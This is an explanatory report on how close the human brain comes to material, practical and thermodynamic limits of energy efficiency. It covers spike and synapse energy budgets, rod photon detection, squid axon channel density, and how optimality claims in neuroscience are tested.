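# Is the brain near the limit of what its materials allow? Biological optimality and energy efficiency

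## The brain's parts, its power supply and the limits in question

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Biologists have long asked whether natural selection has pushed its cells, signals and wiring close to the best that living tissue permits. Engineers have long asked whether a machine built from other materials could do the same work using far less energy.

Published estimates of how close the brain is to its physical limits differ by a factor of roughly a hundred million. A preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), estimates that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum power that physics allows for its computing and communication. Jacob Cannell concludes in the online essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of fundamental limits, given its size. But Levy and Calvert (2021) find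 in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* that a neuron's computation uses a hundred million times more energy than the least possible.

Some of this spread comes from how the brain's computation is counted. The preprint and Levy and Calvert both measure against the least energy that physics allows, but the preprint assumes about six billion billion high-precision arithmetic operations a second and counts 128 erased bits for each. As far as anyone knows, neurons do not work with sixteen-digit numbers, and a smaller count would proportionally widen the gap between the brain's energy use and the physical minimum. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about which limit to use. Cannell uses the best that conventional computers could ever do, which is a much easier standard to meet. Other admirers use no limit at all. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can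 Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the brain "amazingly energy-efficient" by comparison with a supercomputer.

This report uses four terms repeatedly. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of a hundred million, or 10^8, is eight orders of magnitude. A joule is about the energy needed to lift a 100-gram apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

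### One signal, from cell to cell

A neuron is a cell that receives and passes on electrical signals. It has a cell body, branching fibres that bring signals in (the dendrites) and a single fibre, which also branches, that takes signals out (the axon). A thin fatty membrane encloses all of this, with salt water on both sides. Some of the proteins in the membrane are ion channels, pores that open to let particular charged atoms through. Others are ion pumps, which use energy to push charged atoms against the direction in which they would otherwise drift.

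The energy comes from ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy inside cells. The most important pump uses one ATP molecule each time it moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in. A resting neuron therefore has a surplus of sodium outside, a surplus of potassium inside and a voltage of about 70 millivolts across its membrane, with the inside negative. These differences store energy, but ions leak back across the membrane, so the pumps have to run whether or not any signal is passing.

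A spike, the brief all-or-nothing voltage pulse that neurons use as a signal, arrives along the axon of another cell. It reaches a synapse, the contact point between two neurons, where a very narrow gap separates the axon's ending from the receiving dendrite. Calcium flows into the ending, which releases a small packet of a chemical transmitter (usually glutamate, in the cortex) into the gap. The glutamate opens channels in the dendrite, sodium flows in, and the voltage there rises a little.

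One synapse usually has little effect by itself. The small voltage rises from many synapses add up on their way to the cell body, while inhibitory synapses counteract them. If the total passes a threshold, sodium channels near the start of the axon open rapidly. Sodium flows in and reverses the voltage for about a thousandth of a second, until potassium flowing out restores it. This reversal is a new spike. Each stretch of membrane triggers the next, so the spike travels at full height to every ending of the axon, where the sequence starts again at the next set of synapses.

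Very little of this uses ATP at the moment it happens, because the ions are moving down their electrochemical gradients. The ATP is used afterwards, when pumps move the ions back. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how much energy this takes in a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet). Lennie scaled up figures for rat neurons to account for the longer fibres and more numerous synapses of human ones. The average cell in this estimate has about 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex, 10 millimetres of dendrite and 17,500 synapses, half of which fail to release any transmitter on a given spike.

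One spike in such a cell uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Just over half of that energy goes to pumping out the ions that entered the receiving cells at the synapses, and a third goes to restoring the axon. The cell's own dendrites account for about 6%. Most of the remainder is used to release and recycle the transmitter, which involves neighbouring support cells called astrocytes. A cell gets roughly 10^-19 joules from one ATP molecule, so the whole spike uses roughly 2 × 10^-10 joules.

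This calculation depends on many assumed values, some of which strongly affect the result. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* reports that synapses release transmitter on only about 20% of spikes. If that holds for the human cortex, the largest item in Lennie's energy budget shrinks by more than half.

Most long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty layer that stops current from leaking out. Few ions cross the membrane where myelin covers it, so the pumps have fewer to move back, and the spike also travels faster. Cannell gives a top speed of about 100 metres per second; thin axons without myelin are much slower. Bundles of myelinated axons make up the white matter, which is about half of the human brain according to *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI designers might borrow from biology. The grey matter contains the cell bodies, dendrites and most of the synapses.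 White matter uses 20 to 25% as much energy as grey matter, according to *How Much Energy Does the Brain Use?* (Richardson, 2019), an interview with the Cambridge zoologist Simon Laughlin.

### The power supply and the headline numbers

Blood carries glucose and oxygen to the brain's cells through an estimated 400 miles of capillaries. The cells break down the glucose and get 30 to 32 molecules of ATP from each molecule, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). The brain stores very little fuel, so a few minutes without blood flow can kill neurons. In the interview with Richardson, Laughlin says it stores so little because storage cells would take up room between neurons, which would lengthen the connections and increase the energy needed for every signal. This explanation is plausible, but the interview doesn't include a test of it.

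The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest. In early childhood the share can reach half. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use only about 5% above the resting level, so its power use stays close to 20 watts during both rest and mental effort.

Two rough calculations put the brain's power use at about 20 watts. Lennie cites a typical glucose consumption of 77 milligrams a minute for the whole brain in young adults. Burning a milligram of glucose releases about 15.6 joules, which gives 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. *Power of a Human Brain*, a web page that collects such estimates, starts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, or 116 watts, and assigns a fifth of that to the brain, which gives 23 watts. Reviews give ranges of 10 to 20 watts (*Information thermodynamics*,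 2024) and 15 to 25 watts (*Human Brain/Cloud Interface*), but differences of this size don't affect any argument about efficiency.

The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. That figure comes from a 2009 study that dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the study covered only four male brains, which places the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, by Roberto Lent's group with the same technique, implies an average of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, has since defended the usual figure against criticism of the sample size and method. The dispute hardly matters for questions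 of energy, since 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of only 1.6. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cortex, with wide variation between people, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

Estimates of the number of synapses vary more. Lennie's table lists 700 million per cubic millimetre of human cortex, or about 3 × 10^14 across the cortex's whole volume. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health*, a review citing earlier counts, gives about half that for the cortex and 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. The wider range is safer to use.

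Firing rates are the hardest of these numbers to determine, because nobody can record from all the neurons in a brain at once. Lennie estimated the average rate in the cortex from its energy supply. He took the ATP that the cortex makes from glucose, subtracted what it uses for resting voltages and for upkeep unrelated to signalling, and divided the rest by the ATP used per spike and the number of neurons. This gave 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one spike every six seconds. The estimate rises to 0.94 if every doubtful value is adjusted to lower the energy used per spike or raise the energy available.

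Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 spikes per second. That is hard to reconcile with Lennie's calculation, in which a cortex averaging 3.1 spikes per second would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, even on the generous assumptions. The discrepancy may arise partly because electrodes find active cells more easily than silent ones, a bias Lennie suspects in recordings from visual cortex. Individual neurons can reach 100 spikes per second for short periods in monkeys doing a task. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) uses a round figure of one spike per second, taken from a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. This is a reasonable middle value and may well be too high for the cortex.

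Many comparisons with computers treat a synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse, as the brain's basic operation. At an average firing rate of one spike per second, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. If the firing rate can be anywhere from 0.16 to 4 spikes per second, the range widens to about 2 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^15, more than two orders of magnitude. Any figure for the brain's energy per operation is subject to that uncertainty, and also depends on whether a synaptic event counts as one operation, ten or a hundred.

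### Three limits

Authors who say that the brain is close to "the limit", or far from it, may mean any of the following.

| Limit | What it describes | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Material limit | The best performance possible for a device built from the brain's own components: membranes, ion channels, salt water and proteins at body temperature | Only different components |
| Practical limit | The best performance thought achievable by conventional computers, which discard information as they work and send signals through lossy wires | New engineering, or a better understanding of what engineering can do |
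| Thermodynamic minimum | The least heat that physics requires a computation to give off, whatever the device consists of | A different temperature, or a computation that discards fewer bits |

The limit on carrying one bit over ten centimetres depends on what carries it. If the carrier must be built from the brain's own components, it will be an axon, which is a leaky tube of salt water, and the material limit depends on how thick the tube is, how many channels it has and how well myelin insulates it. A conventional chip sends the bit by charging a metal wire and then losing the energy as heat. Its practical limit depends on how low the voltage can go before errors become too frequent.

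Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving information. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using further energy. Erasing a bit does require a minimum energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, called the Landauer limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

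No device can use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum, so the material limit and the practical limit both lie at or above it. Either of those two could be the lower one, since protein and salt water might turn out better than silicon and copper for some tasks and worse for others. A brain could sit exactly at its material limit and still use vastly more energy than thermodynamics requires, so it could be correct to call it both optimal and wasteful.

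The dispute over Cannell's essay shows how easily the practical limit can be confused with the thermodynamic minimum. The reply objected that Cannell had invoked thermodynamics for a conclusion that rested on engineering judgements, such as that optical links and superconducting wires are impractical inside a chip. Those judgements may be correct, but a future invention could overturn them, which nobody expects of the second law of thermodynamics. Cannell answered that the claim was only about conventional computers, and agreed that the wording should have been "limits for conventional computation".

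The thermodynamic minimum has the opposite weakness, because it is well established but far from anything engineers can build. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which proposes standard ways of reporting the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, treats limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

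## What a claim that the brain is optimal has to state

Anyone who claims that part of the brain is optimal has to specify the quantity to maximise or minimise, the features evolution could have changed, the constraints it could not avoid, and the alternative designs the real one has to outperform. A neuron has to be compared with far fewer alternatives when the standard is the limit set by its materials than when it is the thermodynamic minimum.

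Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, write the claim as an equation. The symbol θ stands for the features that can vary, such as the number of channels in a membrane, and U(θ) for the performance of a design with those features. The optimal design is then

θ* = argmax U(θ),

which means the θ that gives the largest U among the designs that the constraints allow. The hard part is choosing U. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and nobody can calculate how many extra offspring a faster spike is worth. Researchers therefore use something they can measure or model, such as speed, information or energy use, and assume that the animal benefits from having more of it (or less).

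Even with all of this specified, "optimal" can mean several things. Suppose a neuron could have any of the six designs in the table, and evolution can move only one row up or down at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Signal speed (metres per second) | Energy per signal (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 10 |
| F | 6 | 11 |

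If only speed matters, E is the global optimum, the best of all the designs. B is a local optimum, faster than its neighbours A and C. A population that reached B would stay there because every small change would make the signal slower.

One design dominates another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. E dominates F because it is faster and uses less energy. F is still faster than the other four designs, so it would look impressive beside one picked at random. The designs that no other design dominates make up the Pareto frontier, which here consists of A, B and E. A is the slowest of the six, but it is on the frontier because it uses the least energy.

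Choosing between A, B and E requires an exchange rate between speed and energy. E is best if saving one unit of energy is worth less than half a metre per second, B is best if it is worth between half a metre and three metres per second, and A is best if it is worth more. A researcher who could pick the exchange rate after seeing the animal could call any of the three optimal.

### Rod cells and single photons

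Light arrives in whole photons, so no detector can respond to less than one, whatever its material. The rods, the eye's receptors for dim light, reach this limit. *Responses of retinal rods to single photons* (Baylor, Lamb and Yau, 1979) reports recordings of the current through individual toad rods during dim flashes of a fixed strength. The responses clustered around two sizes, zero and about one picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere), 5% of the current that flows in darkness. Brighter flashes produced a response more often, in the proportions expected if a single photon caused each one.

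A rod needs enormous amplification to do this. *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* (Rieke and Baylor, 1998) describes the steps. The photon changes the shape of one molecule of the pigment rhodopsin, which then activates at least 1,000 copies of another protein within a second. Each copy switches on an enzyme molecule, and each enzyme molecule destroys at least 50 molecules of the messenger that holds the rod's channels open. Several hundred channels close, which keeps at least a million ions from entering the cell.

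Rieke and Baylor call rods "nearly perfect photon counters", but this applies mainly to photons that a rod has absorbed. A photon travelling lengthwise through a human rod has about a 50% chance of being absorbed, and an absorbed photon triggers a response about two-thirds of the time, so only about one photon in three registers. Rods are also slow. A mammalian rod's response to a dim flash lasts about 0.3 seconds, and in the dark, rod vision cannot follow a flicker faster than about three cycles per second. Cones, which handle bright light, can follow 50 to 60. So rods have reached a physical limit on the smallest signal they can detect, but not on the share of photons they catch or on their speed. Their sensitivity also isn't evidence of low energy use, because sodium constantly flows into a rod in the dark and pumps have to keep removing it.

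It is harder to show that a whole person can detect one photon, because the signal also has to be distinguishable from noise in the retina and brain. In 1942, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne found that people could see flashes from which the eye absorbed five to seven photons. These photons fell on an area with about 500 rods, so individual rods must have been responding to single photons, but the observer needed several photons to see the flash.

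In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a light source that produces photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon of each pair, which confirmed that the other was heading towards the observer's eye. In each trial the observer said which of two moments had contained the light, and how confident they were. Three young men completed more than 30,000 trials, of which 2,420 contained a confirmed single photon. They chose correctly in 51.6% of those, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a result this good about 5% of the time. In the trials where they felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

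A score of 51.6% is close to the best that could be expected. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina, so an observer who never missed a signal and guessed otherwise would have scored about 53%. But none of the three men's individual results was statistically significant, and other evidence suggests that people can't reliably detect single photons. According to *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, estimates of the smallest number of absorbed photons that a person can detect range from a few to several tens, and researchers who used a single-photon source in one experiment concluded that people detected hardly any single-photon responses. The evidence for single-photon detection is very strong for rods but suggestive at best for whole observers.

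### Sodium channels in the squid's giant axon

Much of what biologists know about spikes comes from the squid's giant axon. In 1975 Alan Hodgkin, who with Andrew Huxley had worked out how the axon produces spikes, suggested that it had evolved the density of sodium channels at which spikes travel fastest.

More channels let sodium in faster, which speeds up the spike. But each channel has charged parts that shift when the voltage changes, and shifting them uses current that would otherwise change the voltage further. Past some density, adding channels therefore slows the spike. Hodgkin's suggestion was a proper optimality claim because it specified the quantity (speed), the variable (channel density), the constraint (the charge that each channel carries) and the alternatives (all the other densities).

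The claim also seems to be wrong. Crotty, Sangrey and Levy (2006), in *Metabolic Energy Cost of Action Potential Velocity*, report that in simulations the channel density that gives the fastest action potential differs from the measured density by a factor of two. In a model that represents the movement of the channel's charges more realistically, it differs by more than a factor of four.

Crotty and colleagues propose that evolution has instead minimised the energy needed for a given speed. They held the speed of a simulated axon at the measured 21.2 metres per second, varied the channel density and the axon's width together, and calculated the energy use due to the sodium that drives the rising part of the spike. Energy use was lowest at a channel density of 170 millisiemens per square centimetre (a measure of electrical conductance per area). The usual measured values are 120 and 130.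 Energy use barely changes between 140 and 220, and a plausible change to one uncertain input, the charge on the channels, moves the minimum to 130, which is a much better match than Hodgkin's.

But the rising part accounts for only about a third of the spike's energy. The total has no minimum near the measured density and increases as channels are added, so minimising it would require the lowest density at which the axon still fires reliably. In the simulations, the design that used the least energy on the rising part used about 6% more overall than the axon with its standard measured values. Crotty and colleagues reasonably argue that most of the remaining energy use depends on the timing of the potassium channels, which evolution could adjust separately. Even so, "the squid axon minimises energy" would be a poor summary of their result.

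Researchers have found other features of the same axon to be near-optimal for other goals. Seely and Crotty (2009), in *Optimization of the leak conductance in the squid giant axon*, conclude that the leakiness of the axon's membrane appears to be optimal for its firing frequency. Crotty and Sangrey (2011) find that spikes travel fastest when the potassium reversal potential, the voltage at which potassium has no net flow in or out, is close to its measured value. These two results and the match between channel density and one part of the axon's energy use could all be correct, since different features may matter for different purposes. But anyone who tries several goals for each feature will find some matches by luck.

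### Reasons to expect efficiency, and reasons for doubt

The main reason to expect an efficient brain is that the brain uses a large share of the body's energy, so natural selection should act strongly on its efficiency. An animal that could think equally well on less energy would need less food or could raise more young. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the brain's energy use is high enough to presume that it is highly optimised for thermodynamic efficiency. Jeremy Niven and Simon Laughlin argued in 2008 that energy use was a selective pressure on the evolution of the senses, and Laughlin and Peter Sterling use similar reasoning in much of their book *Principles of Neural Design*.

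Selection for saving energy should make brains use less energy than they otherwise would, but this argument doesn't show how close they have come to any limit. Wolpert himself expects the machinery that carries a bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limits. He also thinks that so little is known about how the brain computes that nobody can yet state precisely how it balances energy against performance. In the equation, this means that U is unknown for the brain as a whole.

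Evolution can also fall short of an optimum even when the goal is clear. Młynarski and colleagues mention that a species may still be adapting, or that a steady supply of harmful mutations may hold it back. They also analyse a simple model neuron that has two adjustable features and must signal which of three situations an animal is in. They find four equally good settings for those features. If real neurons are like this, the setting a species ends up with may also depend on where its ancestors started.

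The best-known attack on this way of thinking is a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They complained that biologists divide an animal into separate traits, invent a purpose for each one and, when a purpose turns out to be wrong, invent another. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on arches has them, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them. Traits can likewise be by-products of other traits, leftovers from ancestors or results of chance. The history of research on the squid axon looks uncomfortably like what Gould and Lewontin described, because when maximum speed failed as an explanation, researchers proposed least energy instead.

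Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith answered this kind of criticism in their 1990 paper *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*. They argued that biologists use optimality models to test particular guesses about the goal, the available options and the constraints, not to test whether natural selection produces optimal animals, which they take as a working assumption. When a prediction fails, at least one of the guesses is wrong, and replacing it is ordinary science as long as the new version makes predictions that could also fail.

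The revised squid hypothesis meets that standard, because it predicts that the best channel density does not depend on speed and should be about the same in other axons without myelin. So far the evidence is mixed. Crotty and colleagues cite an estimate for the crayfish of 1.2 to 1.7 times the squid's density, which fits the prediction. A marine worm called *Myxicola* has a density of 46, far below the predicted 170, but its sodium channels work somewhat differently, so the model may not apply to them.

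I don't think Gould and Lewontin's objection survives this reply as a reason to stop building optimality models.

The success of a model that assumes optimality can provide little evidence that the brain is optimal in general. It is better evidence of what a particular feature is for. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a review of models of how animals see movement, uses optimisation in this more modest way. If a model optimised for a task develops a feature that the real circuit also has, the feature probably helps with the task.

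### Testing against random designs

Młynarski and colleagues offer a way to measure how optimised a system is, instead of assuming that it is optimal. They give each possible design a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is again its performance. If β is zero, every design is equally likely, as if evolution had produced one at random. As β grows, better designs become more likely, and at infinite β only the best remain. The researcher then estimates which β best explains the measured cells and tests whether zero would explain them just as well.

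They convert the answer to a score where 0 is the average performance of random designs and 1 is the best possible. In the invented example, F would score 0.4 for speed. E would score 1 for speed but −1 for saving energy, because it uses more energy than the average design.

The first real test used 250 cells from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The proposed goal was sparseness, meaning that a cell should stay nearly silent for most natural images and respond strongly to a few. The test compared each cell's receptive field (the pattern of light that drives it) with a million random patterns. Of the 250 cells, 204 did better than 95% of the random patterns. The population as a whole scored 0.69, but scores varied widely within it. One group of 135 cells scored 0.94, another group of 95 scored 0.52, and the remaining 20 scored about zero. The low scorers may serve another goal, or may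 be useful only in combination with other cells.

The choice of goal made even more difference in 117 cells from the rat retina. The cells scored 0.85 for predictive coding, in which a cell signals the difference between the current light and the light predicted from past light. They did worse than random designs at transmitting as much information as possible about the light at each instant. The predictive coding score also depended on the constraints, falling from 0.85 to 0.74 when the comparison included filters without the first analysis's limits on shape and timing.

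Młynarski and colleagues distinguish being optimal from beating random designs, which is a much weaker result. With enough data, even a trivial advantage over chance becomes statistically significant. The result also depends on which random designs count as possible, since almost any working cell would look good against a range full of useless designs. They also warn that a more flexible goal makes optimality easier to claim. Their own analysis of neuron positions in a small worm gave scores above 0.9, but they used the same data to estimate how steeply the penalty for a connection rises with its length.

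### Testing several goals at once

A cell's poor performance on one goal may be a sensible compromise with another. In *Neural Optimization*, Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021) recommend checking for this by simulating many possible designs, finding the Pareto frontier and seeing where real cells fall. A cell's distance from the frontier shows how much it could improve on one goal without losing on another, and its position along the frontier shows which goal has counted for more. Researchers using this method still have to choose the goals, but they don't have to decide in advance how much of one is worth giving up for another.

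Some brainstem cells, for example, help locate sounds by detecting signals that arrive from both ears at the same moment. Researchers varied the sizes and channel densities of model cells and compared the results with measured cells. The real cells were close to the frontier between performance and energy use. Their performance was almost as good as possible, and they saved energy only where doing so did not reduce performance. Pallasdies and colleagues describe this as "function first, energy second". If that pattern is common, many neurons will use more energy than they would need to do a slightly worse job, and a study that measured only energy would wrongly call them wasteful.

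For complicated behaviour there is often no model to simulate, so some researchers look for the frontier in the measurements themselves. Under certain assumptions, the best compromises between two goals lie on a straight line between two specialists, each ideal for one goal. With three goals, they fill a triangle. Measurements of how fast and in which direction the worm *C. elegans* moves form a triangle whose corners correspond to roaming, staying in one area and resting. The natural interpretation is that the worm trades off exploring, exploiting nearby food and saving energy.

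The usual statistical test for such triangles is unreliable, however. It shuffles the measurements and checks whether a triangle fits the real data better than the shuffled data. Shuffling removes every correlation between traits, including those that come from shared ancestry or the mechanics of the body, so Pallasdies and colleagues warn that the test tends to overstate significance. A triangle can therefore suggest which goals to investigate, but showing that the animal actually trades them off requires a model of the mechanism or an experiment.

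## Whether spikes and synapses could run on less energy

Biologists understand spikes well enough to calculate the least energy one could use, which they can't yet do for most of what the brain does. How much this matters depends on how much of the brain's energy goes to spikes. Published energy budgets for the cortex and cerebellum imply that spikes use between about a tenth and almost half of the energy used for signalling.

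### How an energy budget works

To build an energy budget, researchers estimate how many ions cross the membrane during each kind of signalling, using measured currents, cell sizes and numbers of synapses. They convert ions to ATP, at one molecule for every three sodium ions pumped out. Removing one calcium ion also takes one ATP, because the cell swaps it for three sodium ions that the pump must then remove. Multiplying by the average firing rate and the number of cells gives a total for each gram of tissue, which researchers can compare with the energy the tissue gets from glucose.

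Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) is the best-known budget of this kind. It covers rodents and assumes that each neuron fires four times a second. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, lists the main figures in *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*. Each spike uses 384 million ATP molecules to restore the cell's own membrane and 328 million for its effects at synapses. Maintaining the resting voltage takes another 440 million per second, whether or not the cell fires.

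Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget overestimated how much sodium enters a cortical axon during a spike. Nobody had measured the amount, so they calculated the theoretical minimum and multiplied it by four, a factor that Hodgkin had estimated for the squid's giant axon. Measurements published in 2009 gave a factor of only 1.24 for pyramidal cells in the cortex. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) applied the new factor to the old budget in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The estimated energy for spikes fell by 69%, and synapses replaced spikes as the largest item.

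The 2001 budget matched measured glucose use. It gave 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for signalling. If upkeep (work such as replacing proteins and fats, which cells do whether or not they signal) takes a quarter of all energy, the total is 40, in the middle of the measured range of 33 to 50 for different parts of the rat cortex. With the same share for upkeep, the corrected budget gives a total of 27, which is too low. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that upkeep takes more than a quarter. If it takes half, the total rises to 41. A match with measured glucose use is therefore weak evidence that the separate items are right, since the 2001 total matched even though its largest item was more than three times too high.

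The table gives each item as a percentage of signalling energy, which excludes upkeep. Lennie gave his figures as shares of all the energy the cortex uses, so those in the human row have been converted to match the others.

| Budget | Spikes | Currents in receiving cells | Resting voltages | Transmitter release and recycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent cortex (Attwell and Laughlin) | 47 | 34 | 13 | 6 |
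| Rodent cortex (Howarth and colleagues) | 21 | 50 | 20 | 9 |
| Rodent cerebellum (Howarth and colleagues) | 17 | 22 | 54 | 7 |
| Human cortex (Lennie) | 11 | 14 | 73 | 2 |

Maintaining resting voltages takes the largest share of the cerebellum's energy because of its granule cells, tiny neurons with very long axons. A Purkinje cell, the large neuron that carries the cerebellum's output, uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell. But there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, so granule cells together use two-thirds of the cerebellum's signalling energy.

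Resting voltages dominate Lennie's budget for a different reason. A human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's in his estimate, but human neurons fire only 0.16 times a second. Lennie also took his figures for the energy used by spikes from the 2001 budget, including the squid factor. If human spikes are as economical as those of rodent pyramidal cells, each uses about 1.8 billion ATP molecules instead of 2.4 billion, and the cortex has enough energy for a firing rate of about 0.22 spikes per second.

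That is still far below the signalling rate of about 1.2 per second that Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018) estimated for excitatory synapses in the awake human cortex, which is itself roughly a quarter of the rate in rats. *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* based the estimate on ion counts and several kinds of metabolic measurement. In both species, it assigned about 70% of the cortex's energy to signalling and 30% to upkeep, whereas Lennie assigned about half to each. The proportions are nearly reversed in white matter, which may be one reason why estimates of upkeep are higher for the whole brain than for grey matter.

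Estimates of how much energy synapses use also disagree, because synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, estimated this energy use from how glucose consumption and synapse density change together as animals mature. In adults, synapses accounted for roughly 50 to 80% of the cortex's glucose use. For rats, the estimated share is about twice that in Attwell and Laughlin's 2001 budget. Karbowski suspects that the difference comes from the release probability, which Attwell and Laughlin assumed to be 0.25 and Karbowski's model puts at 0.45 for rat visual cortex. Measured values range from 0.05 to 0.7. Karbowski's method is rough, since a few of the fitted shares exceeded 100%.

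### The least sodium that a spike needs

A cell membrane stores electrical charge, and changing its voltage requires a definite amount of it:

charge = capacitance × change in voltage.

A membrane's capacitance is the charge it holds per volt, and for a square micrometre of ordinary membrane it is about 10^-14 farads. A spike changes the voltage by about 0.1 volts, so the patch needs 10^-14 × 0.1 = 10^-15 coulombs of charge. Each sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs, so at least 6,200 ions have to enter. Pumping them out again takes a third as many ATP molecules, or about 2,100.

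According to *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010), a pyramidal cell in the cortex reaches its 10,000 output synapses in grey matter through about four centimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres wide. This axon has about 38,000 square micrometres of membrane, so one spike needs at least 236 million sodium ions, or roughly 80 million ATP molecules.

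This minimum assumes a fixed spike height and membrane area, so it is a narrower standard than the material limit. A spike half as tall would need half the charge. In Sengupta and colleagues' model of the squid axon, energy use fell substantially when the spike shrank from 98 to 40 millivolts. Making axons thinner or wrapping more of them in myelin would also reduce the charge needed. But a small spike is easier to confuse with electrical noise, thin axons conduct signals slowly, and myelin takes up space.

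### How much sodium actually enters

The excess ratio is the sodium that enters during a spike divided by the minimum needed to reach the same voltage. A ratio of 1 means that no sodium is wasted. The ratio exceeds 1 mainly because the sodium and potassium currents overlap. If the potassium channels open before the sodium channels have closed, the two currents partly cancel, so the cell needs extra sodium, and the pump has to move all of it back out.

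*Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibres* (Alle, Roth and Geiger, 2009) reported a ratio of only 1.3 in mossy fibres, which are thin axons in a part of the rat brain involved in memory. The fibres' sodium channels close quickly and their potassium channels open late, so the currents barely overlap. *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian neurons* (Carter and Bean, 2009) reported the ratio of 1.24 for pyramidal cells that Howarth and colleagues used, and a ratio of about 2 for Purkinje cells, which fire rapidly.

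Sengupta and colleagues used published models of seven kinds of neuron to calculate how much sodium enters, then searched for channel properties that would reduce that amount without making the spike shorter. The ratios below are calculated from their figures.

| Model neuron | Spike height (millivolts) | Excess ratio | Lowest ratio found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon at 6.3°C | 98 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
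| Crab leg motor neuron | 106 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Honeybee Kenyon cell (involved in learning) | 61 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mouse fast-spiking cortical cell | 129 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 56 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Rat cerebellar granule cell | 69 | 1.04 | not tested |
| Mouse thalamic relay neuron | 65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Much of the squid's large ratio is due to cold. At 18°C the same model gives 3.85, close to Hodgkin's estimate, because warm channels open and close faster and the currents overlap for less time. A mammal's body heat should therefore reduce the energy each spike uses, but it may not reduce the total. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* reports that cortical neurons also fire more often when warm, especially above about 37°C.

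Some of these figures are less certain than others. Howarth and colleagues warn that the granule cell model was adapted from a turtle neuron model to a rat by speeding up the channels fivefold. The lowest ratios also come from a search that required the cell to keep firing but didn't check whether a single protein could have all the chosen properties. Sengupta and colleagues point out that real channels can be as fast as the ones their search selected. But a channel that is both fast and able to carry a large current may be impossible.

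The voltage trace of a spike doesn't show how much energy it used. Sengupta and colleagues produced two spikes of the same height and width, one of which took in 76% more sodium than the other. Only the difference between the inward sodium current and the outward potassium current changes the voltage, so two large currents can have the same effect as two small ones.

Pyramidal cells, which make up most of the neurons in the cortex, already seem to use close to the minimum energy for spikes of their height in axons of their size. Reducing their ratio from 1.24 to 1 would cut the energy for spikes by about 19%. Spikes take 21% of signalling energy in the corrected budget, so the cortex would use about 4% less signalling energy overall.

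### What the costlier cells gain

Fast-spiking cells in the cortex mostly inhibit their neighbours, and they can fire at very high rates. They have a strong potassium current that ends each spike early. Sodium channels that have been open for a while normally inactivate and can't reopen until the voltage has been low for a time. In fast-spiking cells the spike ends before many channels have inactivated, so the cell is soon ready to fire again. But sodium is still flowing in when the potassium current starts, so the mechanism that makes these cells fast also makes them use more energy.

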